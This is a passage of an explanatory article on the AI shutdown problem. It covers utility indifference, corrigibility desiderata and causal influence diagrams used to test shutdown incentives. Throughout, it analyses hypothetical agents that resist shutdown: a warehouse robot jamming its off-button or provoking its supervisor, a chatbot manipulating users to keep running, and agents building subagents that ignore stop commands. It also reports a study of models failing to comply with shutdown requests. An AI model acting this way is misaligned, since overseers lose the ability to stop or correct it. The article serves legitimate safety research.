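# Causal influence diagrams and shutdown incentives in utility-indifferent agents

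## The shutdown problem and the indifference proposal

Utility indifference is a proposal for building artificial agents that people can switch off. The agent receives a compensating reward whenever a person asks it to shut down, and the designer sets the size of that reward so that the agent expects to do equally well with or without the request. Such an agent should have no motive to resist being shut down or to bring it about. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed the idea in 2010. He and others soon found ways in which an indifferent agent still misbehaves. Researchers have more recently studied the design using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs that show how an agent's decisions, its rewards and the rest of its environment affect one another.

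### Why an agent would avoid shutdown

These agents follow whichever policy has the highest expected reward. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in every situation it may meet. A reward is a number that scores an outcome, and a policy's expected reward is the average of its possible rewards, each weighted by its probability.

Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward of 1 for each parcel it sorts. It sorts 10 parcels a day unless its supervisor presses a shutdown button first thing in the morning, in which case it sorts none. The supervisor does this on half of all days, so the robot's expected reward is 5 per day. The robot can jam the button in the time it takes to sort one parcel, which cuts the chance of a successful press to one in ten. It would then sort 9 parcels with probability 0.9, for an expected reward of 8.1, so it jams the button.

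That calculation does not depend on the agent wanting to survive. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an encyclopedia article, gives the example of an agent that produces paperclips and resists being switched off because it expects fewer paperclips afterwards. Adding a shutdown routine to the agent's code without changing its goal does not help. If the agent can edit its own code, it will remove the routine, because being shut down would reduce the number of paperclips.

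Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions how far this reasoning applies, because an agent may have many goals at once, including respect for what people want. Staying switched on may serve one goal and damage another, so concluding that an agent will resist shutdown because self-preservation is useful requires a premise about what else it values, and how much. The objection is fair, but the robot satisfies this premise by design because it is rewarded only for parcels. The shutdown problem concerns agents whose designers may have left something out of the reward without noticing. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted shutdown requests into recorded work sessions and found that seven current models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the kind of task. No model complied fully in every scenario.

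### Corrigibility and the three-step model

The robot lacks corrigibility. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein et al., 2015) defines a corrigible agent as one that tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and sets four minimum requirements. The agent must tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help with them. It must not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, it should tend to repair it, or at least tell someone. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it even as it rewrites itself or builds other systems, so any agent it creates must be corrigible too.

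Soares and colleagues reject one obvious approach, which is to penalize the agent for deception and for blocking the shutdown button. The agent would still gain from the button staying unpressed, so penalties would only lead it to search for a method that the definition of "blocking" doesn't cover. Even if the search is likely to fail, they see no sense in running a program that will harm its makers if the search succeeds. They want a reward that gives the agent no reason to search.

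They use the shutdown button as a small test case for correction in general and do not plan to fit such buttons to real machines. Their model has three steps, given here in the notation Carey and Everitt (2023) later used in *Human Control*. The agent makes a first decision, D1. It then observes the shutdown signal, H, which is 0 if the human requests shutdown and 1 if not; in the 2015 version, H = 0 means that someone has pressed the button. Finally, the agent makes a second decision, D2, which may or may not be to shut down. The chance of a press can depend on D1. At D1, the agent could jam the button, persuade the supervisor not to press it, or build a second machine that ignores it.

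Two rewards go into the model. The normal reward, RN, is the designers' first attempt at writing down the task, and they do not trust it. The shutdown reward, RS, scores how well the agent has shut down. Soares and colleagues simply assume that somebody has a usable RS, and admit that this is unrealistic. Neither reward need match the human's own utility, U. The problem is to combine RN and RS into a single reward, R, for the agent to maximise, and a satisfactory R has to meet five desiderata:

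1. If the human presses the button, the agent has an incentive to shut down.
2. The agent has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. The agent has no incentive to press the button itself or to bring about a press in some other way.
4. The agent has an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises RN.

Thorstad drops the third item on the list from his version of the problem, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. The next calculation shows why Soares and colleagues included it.

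### Why a fixed shutdown reward fails

The simplest combination gives the agent RN when H = 1. When H = 0, it gives a fixed reward c for shutting down and a smaller reward for continuing. This satisfies the first desideratum, because shutting down yields the highest reward after a press. The problem arises earlier, at D1, where the agent compares the reward it expects with a press to the reward it expects without one.

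In this example, the robot can interfere in two ways, each of which loses it one parcel. Jamming the button lowers the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1, and provoking the supervisor raises it to 0.9.

| First decision | Expected reward | c = 5 | c = 10 | c = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × c | 7.5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Jam the button | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × c | 8.6 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
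| Provoke the supervisor | 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × c | 5.4 | 9.9 | 14.4 |

If the shutdown reward is 5, the robot jams the shutdown button, and if it is 15, the robot provokes the supervisor into pressing it. The robot keeps working on its parcels only when the reward is set to the middle value.

Soares and colleagues prove that both failures occur in general. Their Theorem 1 covers any action that lowers the agent's normal reward and makes a press less likely. The agent prefers such an action to leaving the button alone whenever c is below a certain threshold. This threshold is the normal reward under the action minus a correction. The correction is the lost reward multiplied by the chance of no press when the agent leaves the button alone, divided by the change in that chance. For jamming, the threshold is 9 − (1 × 0.5)/0.4 = 7.75. Theorem 2 covers actions that lower the normal reward but make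 a press more likely. Here the correction is added, so the robot starts provoking its supervisor once c exceeds 10.25. This second case is more alarming, because an agent that cannot reach its own button but would gain from a press may do damage on purpose until the programmers press it.

The robot behaves when c is between 7.75 and 10.25, but the width of that band depends on how much the robot gives up by interfering. If jamming or provoking takes a tenth of a parcel instead of a whole one, the band shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025. If interference takes nothing, the robot behaves only at c = 10, which is the normal reward. A capable agent will presumably find methods that take very little, so a designer can't rely on aiming for the middle of a wide band.

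The value of c needed to balance the robot's incentives also changes with its circumstances. Suppose a new conveyor belt lets the robot sort 30 parcels a day while c stays at 10. Leaving the button alone is now worth 20 and jamming it is worth 27.1. On a day with only 2 parcels to sort, leaving the button alone is worth 6 and provoking the supervisor is worth 9.1. Soares and colleagues make the same point with an agent that starts out balanced and then wins the lottery.

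The philosopher Elliott Thornley has since proved a more general result, which Thorstad restates. It assumes that the agent's preferences meet a few conditions, most of them standard. If such an agent prefers what happens when the button is left unpressed to what happens when it is pressed, it will reliably try to prevent the press. If it has the opposite preference, it will reliably try to cause the press.

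### Armstrong's detonator

The correction to the agent's utility must therefore change with its prospects. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) described a way to do this five years before the corrigibility paper. It imagines an AI that may be disloyal and a person ready to destroy it with explosives. An ordinary AI that meant to defect would first take control of the explosives or the person. An AI that valued its own destruction exactly as much as a successful defection would skip that step, because it would only make the plan more likely to fail. People can't set the two values equal by hand because they don't know how much the AI values defection. Armstrong therefore computes the correction from the AI's own utility function, which people then don't need to understand.

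He puts a chance event between the button and the explosives, for instance a quantum measurement, X. If X = 1 the explosives go off, and the designers make this nearly certain; if X = 0 they do not. Now group together all possible worlds that share the same history up to the measurement. Within such a group, let E1 be the worlds with X = 1 and E0 the worlds with X = 0, and let U(E1) and U(E0) be the average utilities of the two sets. (These are the AI's utilities, and have nothing to do with the human's.) Worlds in E0 keep their old utility, u. Worlds in E1 get a new one:

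v = u − U(E1) + U(E0)

The formula subtracts the utility the AI expects if the detonation succeeds and adds the utility it expects if the detonation fails. Both sets of outcomes then have the same average utility, so the AI is indifferent to the measurement's result.

A rival suggestion at the time was to make the AI believe that nobody would ever push the button. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, objects that "nobody will ever push the button" is complicated to define in basic terms, and that planting a false belief in a potential superintelligence could have unforeseeable effects. Indifference instead changes the AI's values and leaves its beliefs accurate.

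The 2010 design depends heavily on the chance event. Armstrong recommends a quantum measurement partly because its probability stays constant whatever the AI does. He also wants both outcomes to remain possible until the measurement, because otherwise the correction would require the AI to divide zero by zero.

### The compensating term

Soares and colleagues apply the same correction to the button itself. The agent's reward becomes

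R = RN, if H = 1
R = RS + f(d1), if H = 0

where d1 is the first decision that the agent has actually taken and f is the compensating term:

f(d1) = E[RN | H = 1; d1] − E[RS | H = 0; d1]

The expression E[RN | H = 1; d1] stands for the normal reward that the agent expects after d1, averaged over the cases in which no press comes. It works as a bonus, paying the agent for what it loses through shutdown. The subtracted part is the shutdown reward that the agent expects in the cases with a press, and it cancels any windfall from being shut down. (In the last line of the algorithm that Carey and Everitt print for this design, RN stands where RS seems to be meant.)

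We can compute f without circularity, even though the expected rewards in its definition depend on what the agent will do at D2, which depends on R, which contains f. Because f depends only on the first decision, it is a constant by the time the agent reaches D2 after a press. Adding a constant to every option doesn't change which option is best, so the agent picks whatever maximises RS alone, and we can work out that choice before computing f. The same argument proves Theorem 3, which states that after a press the agent acts as a pure maximiser of the shutdown reward. The design therefore meets the first desideratum.

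What the agent expects at D1 then takes three lines:

E[R; d1] = P(H = 1; d1) × E[RN | H = 1; d1] + P(H = 0; d1) × (E[RS | H = 0; d1] + f(d1))

= P(H = 1; d1) × E[RN | H = 1; d1] + P(H = 0; d1) × E[RN | H = 1; d1]

= E[RN | H = 1; d1]

The second line follows because the two RS terms cancel, and the third because the two probabilities add up to 1. The third line therefore doesn't contain the probability of a press.

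Suppose a clean shutdown gives the robot a reward of RS = 5, which was too low before. The compensating term f is 10 − 5 = 5 if the robot leaves the button alone and 9 − 5 = 4 if it jams the button or provokes the supervisor. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (5 + 5) = 10. Jamming it is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (5 + 4) = 9, and provoking the supervisor is also worth 9. The robot therefore leaves the button alone and carries on with its parcels. When the new conveyor belt arrives, f rises to 25 if the robot leaves the button alone. The three options are then worth 30, 29 and 29, so the robot makes the same choice.

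Theorem 4 states the general result that, of any two first decisions, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected normal reward conditional on no press. It will not give up any normal reward merely to change the chance of a press. Theorem 5 restates the result in terms of behaviour. At its first decision, the agent acts exactly like an RN maximiser that is certain nobody will press the button, and if nobody does, it continues to act like an RN maximiser at D2.

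In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) call this behaviour effective disbelief and explain it with a coin. Someone who is sure that the coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. Someone who has no idea how it will land will do the same if they get the same reward on heads however they bet, because the bet then affects their reward only if the coin lands tails.

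Indifference can lead to odd choices. Suppose a reckless method sorts 12 parcels on a day when nobody stops the robot, but the supervisor stops it on 19 out of 20 days when it uses that method. Without any shutdown reward, the method is worth 0.6 to the robot, against 5 for careful work. The indifferent robot compares 12 with 10 and chooses the reckless method. It predicts the press correctly, but the prediction doesn't affect its choice.

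A harder objection had come up in the comments on *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, the forum post in which Armstrong first presented the idea. One reader imagined an agent that buys a lottery ticket and commits to destroying itself if it loses. The ticket costs 1 and nearly always loses, but the agent survives only in worlds where it has won, with a utility of 99. If indifference sets the value of dying equal to the value of surviving, the agent seems to collect 99 either way. Armstrong replied that his formula compares only worlds with the same history up to the chance event. An agent that sets off the detonator after losing has lost the lottery in both outcomes of that event, so dying is worth no more to it than having lost and survived. The reader withdrew the objection. But the 2015 formula has no protected chance event. It averages over all the cases without a press that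 can follow D1, including both winning and losing tickets, so the lottery argument works against it.

### What the proposal left open

Soares and colleagues found the faults in their own design by constructing two counterexamples by hand. In one, the agent builds an arm that presses its own shutdown button if a coin toss goes badly. In the other, it writes control software for heavy machinery and accepts no inconvenience to make the machines obey a shutdown command. The second follows from Theorem 4, because an agent that will give up nothing to change the chance of a press will also give up nothing to make sure that a press works. Armstrong concedes the same weakness in his own version, in which the AI might dismantle the button if it needed the raw materials, and he concludes that indifference has to be combined with more active measures. Soares and colleagues judged that their design fails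 the fourth desideratum entirely and violates the second and third in some situations, and they declared the shutdown problem "wide-open".

The problem remains open. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, still counts utility indifference as only partly meeting the desiderata. His own design replaces indifference with five separate utilities, weighted so that deference to the human always outranks the task. He proves that in a one-round game such an agent waits for the human and leaves the switch usable. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites the 2015 paper for the view that designing an agent stably indifferent to correction remains an unsolved problem.

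The coin and the machinery expose different faults, and the word "indifferent" does little to distinguish them. It helps to ask three separate questions about any design of this kind. Does the agent gain by controlling the shutdown signal, making the human more or less likely to ask for shutdown? Does it gain by responding to the signal, so that a different instruction would lead it to a different decision? And does it gain by keeping the shutdown channel working, where the channel is whatever turns the instruction into an actual stop, such as a connected button or obedient subagents?

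## Drawing a shutdown design as a causal diagram

Whether an agent gains by controlling the shutdown signal, responding to it or keeping the shutdown channel working depends on what its actions affect and what its reward depends on. A causal influence diagram shows these dependencies so that a reader can trace them from one variable to the next. The reader doesn't need to know how the agent works inside, because the analysis only assumes that the agent is clever enough to do what helps it reach its goals, as Carey, Langlois and colleagues point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020). However, a mistake in the diagram carries over into the conclusions drawn from it.

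### Nodes, arrows and information links

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) introduces the method with a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The system aims to make the person as fit as possible. The right number of calories depends on how active the person is, which the system can't measure, so it relies on the step count from a fitness tracker.

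The diagram has one node for each of these four variables. The calorie recommendation is a decision node, drawn as a rectangle. Fitness, which the system maximises, is drawn as an octagon. The term in the literature for this type of node is "utility node", but "reward node" is clearer in a shutdown problem because the agent's reward and the human's utility can differ. Physical activity and the step count are ordinary nodes, because the agent does not choose them and they are not part of its reward.

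An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. Activity has arrows to the step count and to fitness, and the recommendation has an arrow to fitness. An arrow into a decision is an information link, which means that the agent knows the first node's value when it decides. The step count has an information link to the recommendation but activity does not, so the system must decide without knowing activity. Arrows may not form a loop, so a system cannot, for instance, see the person's future fitness before giving the advice that affects it.

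### From a diagram to a model

The diagram shows which influences exist but not how strong they are. To calculate anything, we need a structural causal influence model, which Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define as a diagram with three additions:

- a random term for each node, which stands for everything the diagram leaves out;
- a structural function for each node except the decisions, which computes the node's value from its random term and from the nodes with arrows into it;
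- a probability distribution over the random terms, which must be independent of one another.

The agent supplies the function for each decision node. This function is the agent's policy, and it can depend only on what the information links let the agent see. Once every decision node has a function, the model gives a probability for every event. The optimal policy maximizes the expected total of the reward nodes.

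In the warehouse example, the supervisor presses the button with probability 0.5 if the robot leaves it alone, 0.1 if the robot jams it, and 0.9 if the robot provokes the supervisor. Let the random term for the signal H be a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. One suitable function produces a press whenever this number is below the probability for the robot's action. When the number is 0.3, the supervisor presses the button if the robot leaves it alone, but not if the robot jams it.

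Other functions give the same three probabilities. Suppose jamming leads to a press when the number is above 0.9 instead of below 0.1. On a day when the number is 0.95, jamming the button causes a press that would not otherwise have happened. The probabilities alone therefore don't determine what would have happened on a particular day if the robot had acted differently. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) uses structural functions throughout his analysis of incentives because he needs to answer such counterfactual questions.

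### Observing a variable and setting it

Carey illustrates another distinction with a garden sprinkler that is on half of the time. Nine times out of ten, the grass is healthy when the sprinkler is on and unhealthy when it is off. Someone who sees healthy grass can conclude that the sprinkler is on with probability 0.9. Someone who lays down healthy turf learns nothing about the sprinkler, and for them the probability is still 0.5. In symbols:

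P(on | healthy) = 0.9
P(on | do(healthy)) = 0.5

The "do" in the second line is the do-operator, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. The operation do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions unchanged. In the diagram, this removes the arrows into X. Setting a variable can therefore affect only variables downstream of it, but we can learn about variables both upstream and downstream by observing it.

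The same gap appears with the shutdown signal. Suppose half of the robot's deliveries arrive damaged, and the robot can sort 10 parcels from a good delivery and 2 from a damaged one. The supervisor presses the button on 90% of days with a damaged delivery and 10% of days with a good one. On days without a press, the robot can expect to sort 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 parcels, because the absence of a press suggests the delivery was good. If a technician rewires the button so that the signal is always H = 1, the robot can expect to sort 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 parcels, because the signal no longer depends on the delivery.

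The compensating term in utility indifference contains the conditional expectation E[RN | H = 1; d1]. Causal indifference, a later design, uses the intervention do(H = 1) instead of conditioning on H = 1.

### The shutdown problem, node by node

Carey and Everitt define a shutdown problem as a model with one agent, two decisions and the following chain of influence:

D1 → H → D2 → S → U

Each step in the chain may pass through further nodes, and the model may have other nodes and arrows besides these.

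As in the 2015 model, D1 is the first decision, H is the shutdown signal and D2 is the second decision. H is an ordinary node even though a person chooses it, because the diagram is used to analyse only the agent's choices. Any function can represent the human's behaviour, including that of someone careless or drowsy. The off-switch game, an earlier model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is narrower because it covers only humans who are rational or approximately rational.

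S is the shutdown event, with S = 0 if the agent and all its subagents have stopped. U is the human's utility.

Separating D2 from S lets the model represent an agent that decides to shut down but fails. For example, an agent that built disobedient subagents at D1 may choose to shut down at D2 while the subagents keep running, which leaves S at 1. With an extra arrow from H directly to S, the model can also represent a human forcibly shutting down the agent, regardless of what the agent decides.

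Soares and colleagues' 2015 model ended with the agent's second decision and its reward. It had no separate variables for whether everything had actually stopped or for the human's utility, so their two counterexamples had to describe such things in words.

Carey and Everitt argue that a model with one signal and two decisions can describe an agent that acts over months, because the model is a snapshot. At any moment, D2 can represent the agent's current decision and D1 everything it did earlier. They add that a system is unlikely to resist further correction once it has shut down. That is reasonable as long as S covers every subagent, which may be hard to establish in practice.

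### The chatbot example

Carey and Everitt's own example is a future chatbot whose training rewards it for keeping people in conversation. Some people value the conversation and others do not. By steering what is said, the chatbot may affect whether a person asks it to stop, and when asked, it may open a new chat window instead of stopping. In their model, every variable except the person's utility has two possible values:

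| Variable | Meaning | Function |
|---|---|---|
| L | Whether the person values the conversation (1) or not (0) | 0 or 1, with equal probability |
| M | Whether the chatbot manipulates the person (the first decision, D1) | The agent's policy |
| H | The person's request | H = M XOR L |
| O | Whether the chatbot carries on (1) or stops (0) (the second decision, D2) | The agent's policy |
| S | The shutdown event | S = O |
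| U | The person's utility | U = S(2L − 1) |

XOR equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so without manipulation H equals L, and people ask for shutdown exactly when they dislike the conversation. With manipulation, people who dislike the conversation let it continue and people who like it ask for it to end. The last function gives the person a utility of 1 if the chatbot runs and they value it, −1 if it runs and they don't, and 0 if it stops.

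Because S = O, this chatbot always stops if it chooses to. It has no subagents and no button that could break, so the model is useful for questions about the signal but not for questions about the shutdown channel.

### Choices that change the answer

The chatbot's model also has no node for the agent's reward. In their text, Carey and Everitt describe a system that maximises conversation time, but the only utility in their model is the person's, U. A reader who takes U as the reward node gets a chatbot with the same goal as the person. That chatbot does best by running only when L = 1, for an expected utility of 0.5, and it has to use the person's request to find out whether L = 1.

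If we add a reward node R = S, so that the chatbot gets 1 for running and 0 for stopping, and make U an ordinary node, the best policy is to always run. The chatbot's reward is then 1, the person's expected utility is 0, and the request has no effect on what the chatbot does.

Marking both R and U as reward nodes isn't safe either. An optimal policy maximises their sum, which for a running chatbot is 2 if the person values the conversation and 0 if not. If the person wanted it gone, the chatbot would have no preference between stopping and continuing. To study an agent whose goals differ from the human's, we must mark only R as a reward node.

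Carey and Everitt let D1 affect S, which covers jammed buttons and disobedient subagents, but they don't give the shutdown channel its own node. The test for an incentive to keep the channel working needs such a node, so it helps to add K, which is 1 if the channel works and 0 if not. An arrow runs from D1 to K, because the agent can maintain the channel or neglect it, and another runs from K to S. The function for S then gives 0 only when the agent decides to stop and the channel works.

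Once K is in the diagram, the designers also have to specify what the shutdown reward RS measures. If RS depends on the event S, there is a path from K through S to the reward. If RS depends only on the decision D2, for instance by rewarding the robot for sending a stop command, a robot whose subagents ignored the command would get the same shutdown reward as one whose subagents obeyed.

**Shared causes.** In the example with damaged deliveries, the state of the parcels affects both the supervisor's signal and the robot's reward, so it needs a node with arrows to H and R. The random terms in a structural causal influence model are independent, so leaving the node out means assuming that the signal and the reward have no common cause except the robot's behaviour. The model would then omit the gap between 9.2 and 6 parcels, as well as the fault that Soares and colleagues found with their coin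 toss. The coin affects the reward directly and the signal through the arm that the agent builds.

Under utility indifference, the reward after a press is RS plus a compensating term, f(d1). The function for R therefore takes the first decision as an input, so by definition the diagram needs an arrow directly from D1 to R. In the earlier calculation, f was 5 if the robot left the button alone and 4 if it jammed it. Without the arrow, this term could not vary with the first decision, and the diagram would describe the fixed shutdown reward that led the robot to jam the button or provoke its supervisor.

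Designers compute f from a model of how the human behaves, and f stays the same when we set a variable from outside. After do(H = 0), for example, the robot still receives the f computed for a supervisor who presses the button on half of all days. Recalculating f after each such change would mean studying a different agent.

Carey and Everitt's algorithm makes f depend on the agent's whole rule for the first decision, D1, whereas Soares and colleagues make it depend on the decision itself. The two versions agree if the agent sees nothing before D1. They can differ if it sees the state of the delivery first, because a rule that reacts to the delivery leads to different decisions on different days but has only one value of f. A structural function can take only the values of nodes as inputs, so an ordinary arrow from D1 can't represent Carey and Everitt's version.

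With these choices made, the diagram for a utility-indifferent warehouse robot has eight nodes:

| Node | Kind | Arrows in from |
|---|---|---|
| State of the delivery | Ordinary | None |
| D1 | Decision | None |
| H | Ordinary | D1, delivery |
| K | Ordinary | D1 |
| D2 | Decision | D1, H |
| S | Ordinary | D2, K |
| R | Reward | D1, H, S, delivery |
| U | Ordinary | S, delivery |

The arrow from D1 to D2 means that the robot remembers what it did. The arrow from H to R shows that the signal determines which of the two rewards counts.

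### Why the arrows have to be causal

Decision analysts have long used influence diagrams to help people make better choices, and not every arrow in their diagrams has to be causal. According to Carey, the only causal claims in the usual kind are about a decision's effects on the variables downstream of it. Those claims are enough to find the best policy, but *Agent Incentives* uses two pairs of diagrams to show that they are not enough to find incentives.

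In the first pair, the true diagram has a decision D that affects a variable X, which affects the reward. The rival diagram lacks the arrow from X to the reward. Suppose, for example, that X always copies D. A reward that copies X then takes the same values under every policy as a reward that copies D directly, so the two diagrams have identical probabilities. But the agent's decision affects its reward through X only in the true diagram, so the agent can have an incentive to control X only in that diagram.

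Suppose X is the shutdown signal, and the records show that whenever a robot provokes its supervisor, the supervisor presses the shutdown button and the robot receives a high reward. The reward may be for the press or for the provocation itself, and the records fit both explanations equally well. The robot gains by controlling the signal only if the reward is for the press.

The second pair concerns what the agent responds to. In the true diagram, Y affects X and the agent observes X. Y might be the supervisor's wish to stop the robot and X the position of the button. The rival diagram reverses the arrow, so the button determines the wish. If the wish and the button always match, the probabilities are again identical. But only in the true diagram does changing the supervisor's wish change the button, which the robot sees and which may change its decision.

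Designers therefore can't work out the right diagram from correlations alone. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowledge of the causal relationships, but note that many of these follow from the design of the agent and its objective. This is partly true for a shutdown design. The arrow from D1 to R exists because someone wrote the compensating term into the reward. The arrow from D1 to H is harder to determine, since it depends on how much the agent can influence the person at the button.

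### Using one-decision tests on a two-decision problem

Everitt and colleagues proved their incentive tests for diagrams with a single decision, but a shutdown problem has two. In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two ways to apply the tests to shutdown problems, both of which have drawbacks.

One way to study a single decision is to fix the agent's policy for all the others. To examine D1, for instance, we could assume that the agent will stop if the button is pressed and otherwise keep working, which makes D2 an ordinary node with a known function. But most definitions of incentives involve an imagined change to the agent's surroundings, and a real agent might adapt its later policy to that change. Everitt, Fox and colleagues say that the one-decision tests apply when nothing else adapts.

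Utility indifference nearly meets this condition for the signal. At D2 the agent maximises RS after a press and RN otherwise. Neither the size of f nor the robot's influence over the button changes that rule, provided the signal gives no information about hidden facts such as the state of the delivery. The shutdown channel is harder to handle, because if a stop command no longer reaches the robot's subagents, the best response to a press may be to switch them off by hand. A policy fixed on the assumption that the channel works would miss this.

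The result can also depend on which policy we fix. Carey gives the example of a combination lock that opens on 9, 9, with one decision for each digit. If the agent enters 9 first, it has an incentive to control the second digit, but if it enters 8 first, it has no such incentive because the lock will stay shut whatever the second digit is.

The other way is to treat the whole policy as one decision, made before anything happens. The agent chooses its rules for D1 and D2 together, so the second can adapt to the first. This approach works only when there is a single agent, and it no longer shows whether an incentive belongs to D1 or D2. But it allows for Carey and Everitt's version of the compensating term, because the agent's rule for D1 is now part of a node's value.

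In a shutdown problem, this approach also cannot test whether the agent has an incentive to respond to the signal. The agent chooses its policy before the signal arrives, so H is downstream of the only decision in the diagram, and a decision cannot respond to something downstream of it. Testing for this incentive requires D2 to be a separate decision, with the policy for D1 fixed. Either approach can test for an incentive to control the signal or the channel.

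Carey also proves that the one-decision test can rule out incentives in problems with several decisions. We first turn every decision except one into an ordinary node. If the test then finds that the arrows leave no room for an incentive at the remaining decision, there is none in the original problem either, whatever policy the agent follows at the other decisions. If the arrows do leave room for an incentive, the agent may still not have one, and we need the functions and probabilities to find out.

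James Fox and colleagues wrote PyCID, an open-source Python library for building and analysing causal influence diagrams. It is useful for larger diagrams, but the robot's diagram has only eight nodes, few enough to check by hand.

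## Testing for an incentive to control the shutdown signal

*Value of control* is what an agent would gain if it could set the shutdown signal. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on the signal if its decision affects its reward through the signal. Suppose a warehouse robot is rewarded for sorting parcels, and sorts more on days when nobody presses its shutdown button. If the button is in a locked office, the robot would gain from setting the signal, but it has no instrumental control incentive because it can't affect whether anyone presses the button. If the robot can reach the button and jam it, it also has an instrumental control incentive, because jamming the button raises its reward by preventing shutdown.

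### From value of control to a control incentive

Everitt and colleagues started in 2019 with value of control. They compared the highest expected reward an agent can reach in a model with the highest it could reach if it also chose the function for one more variable. If the second is higher, the agent has what they called an intervention incentive on that variable. They quote the decision analysts Ross Shachter and David Heckerman, who described value of control as the most a decision maker should pay "a hypothetical wizard" to control the variable. If the robot with the locked office gets 1 for each parcel and nothing for shutting down, it expects 5 parcels a day, because the supervisor presses the button on half of all days. It would expect 10 if it could keep the button unpressed, so the value of controlling the button is 5 parcels a day.

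That is a poor guide to what the robot will do. Carey and colleagues objected in 2020 that a chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even with no way to bring it about. The 2019 paper had already conceded that we may want gravity to be weaker without being able to change it. But it also argued that such cases are worth considering because a diagram is often only an approximation. People have made the game Super Mario run arbitrary code by entering the right sequence of moves, an influence few people would have included in a diagram of the game. Similarly, the robot would gain the 5 parcels a day if the office turned out to be unlocked.

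Carey and colleagues replaced the intervention incentive with a "control incentive", which exists only if the agent's decision is what changes the variable. They renamed it "instrumental control incentive" in the version published in 2021. In a reply to Armstrong and Gorman's critique, *Counterfactual control incentives*, they explained that the new name distinguishes what an agent controls as a means to its goal from what it influences as a side effect.

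The new incentive is possible in only some of the diagrams that allow value of control, but with particular numbers an agent can have the incentive when its value of control is zero. Suppose the robot can jam its button perfectly without reducing its output. It does so and sorts 10 parcels every day, so being able to set the signal directly would not help it. It still has the new incentive, because jamming raises its output from 5 parcels to 10 entirely through the effect on the signal.

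### The nested counterfactual

Carey and colleagues use an example to show how to isolate the part of an effect that runs through one variable. A lecturer is deciding whether to put a lecture online, which would affect students' test results both directly and through attendance. To isolate the effect through attendance, we can ask what the results would be if the lecture stayed offline but attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online. This is a nested counterfactual, because the answer to one hypothetical question (what would attendance have been?) becomes the supposition in another.

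For the shutdown signal, let H_d be the value that H would have taken if the first decision had been d. Let R_{H_d} be the agent's reward when the signal takes that value but everything else follows from the decision the agent actually made. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on H if, under every optimal policy, some alternative decision d gives

E[R_{H_d}] ≠ E[R]

In the shutdown problem, this tests the first decision, D1. The second decision follows a fixed rule, under which the robot stops if the button is pressed and otherwise keeps working.

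*Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, describes the same test with two imagined copies of the agent's decision. One copy affects the world only through the shutdown signal, and the other affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy while keeping the second fixed changes the expected reward, the decision affects the reward through the signal. Giving the agent complete control over the signal would not work as a test, because that would measure value of control again.

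The two copies never differ in reality, so we can't learn directly from records of an agent's behaviour what would happen if they did. Armstrong and Gorman illustrate the difficulty with a mobile game in which an AI chooses opponents for new players. A player who loses to someone with an expensive mace comes to overrate maces and also learns how to use one. Because these changes always happen together, the records can't be used to determine whether a player who learned to use the mace without overrating it would still buy it. The player would buy it if purchases depend on skill, but not if they depend on the player's opinion of the weapon. Designers of a shutdown reward have less difficulty with this because they wrote the function that turns the signal into a reward.

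Carey's thesis includes a longer revision of the work, prepared in the style of a journal article, that changes the definition in two ways. The 2020 version lets the difference in expected reward show up in different situations for different optimal policies. The revision first fixes what the agent has observed and then requires a difference under every optimal policy. This makes no difference to a robot that observes nothing before D1. (The revised wording doesn't specify which alternative decision d is meant, so the 2020 reading, on which any one will do, is the natural one to keep.)

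The second change is that the test applies to sets of variables. Suppose two supervisors must both press their buttons to stop the robot, and the robot can jam either button or both at no cost. All three options are optimal. If the robot has jammed both, restoring either signal alone changes nothing, because the other button is still jammed. The test requires a difference under every optimal policy, so a designer who tested the signals one at a time would find no incentive. But if we restore both signals at once, the robot loses reward whichever option it chose, so it has an instrumental control incentive on the pair.

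### What the arrows can rule out

Part of the test needs no numbers. A diagram with one decision leaves room for an instrumental control incentive on a variable if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to a reward node. For the shutdown signal, the path has the form

D1 → H → R

possibly with other nodes along the way.

An incentive requires a path from D1 through H to R. If no path leads from D1 to H, the signal is the same whatever the agent decides, so H_d equals H. If no path leads from H to R, changing the signal doesn't change the reward. In either case the two expected rewards are equal. To prove that a path makes an incentive possible, Carey constructs a model in which the decision is 0 or 1 and each later node on the path copies the one before it. The agent chooses 1 and gets a reward of 1. If the tested variable instead takes the value it would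 have had under a decision of 0, the reward is 0.

That second half proves only that some set of functions and probabilities produces an incentive. Other sets may not, even with the same arrows. The diagram for the utility-indifferent robot has two qualifying paths, one directly from the signal to the reward and another through the second decision and the shutdown event. The criterion therefore can't rule out an incentive, so we have to calculate whether the robot has one.

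### Applying the test to a plain maximiser

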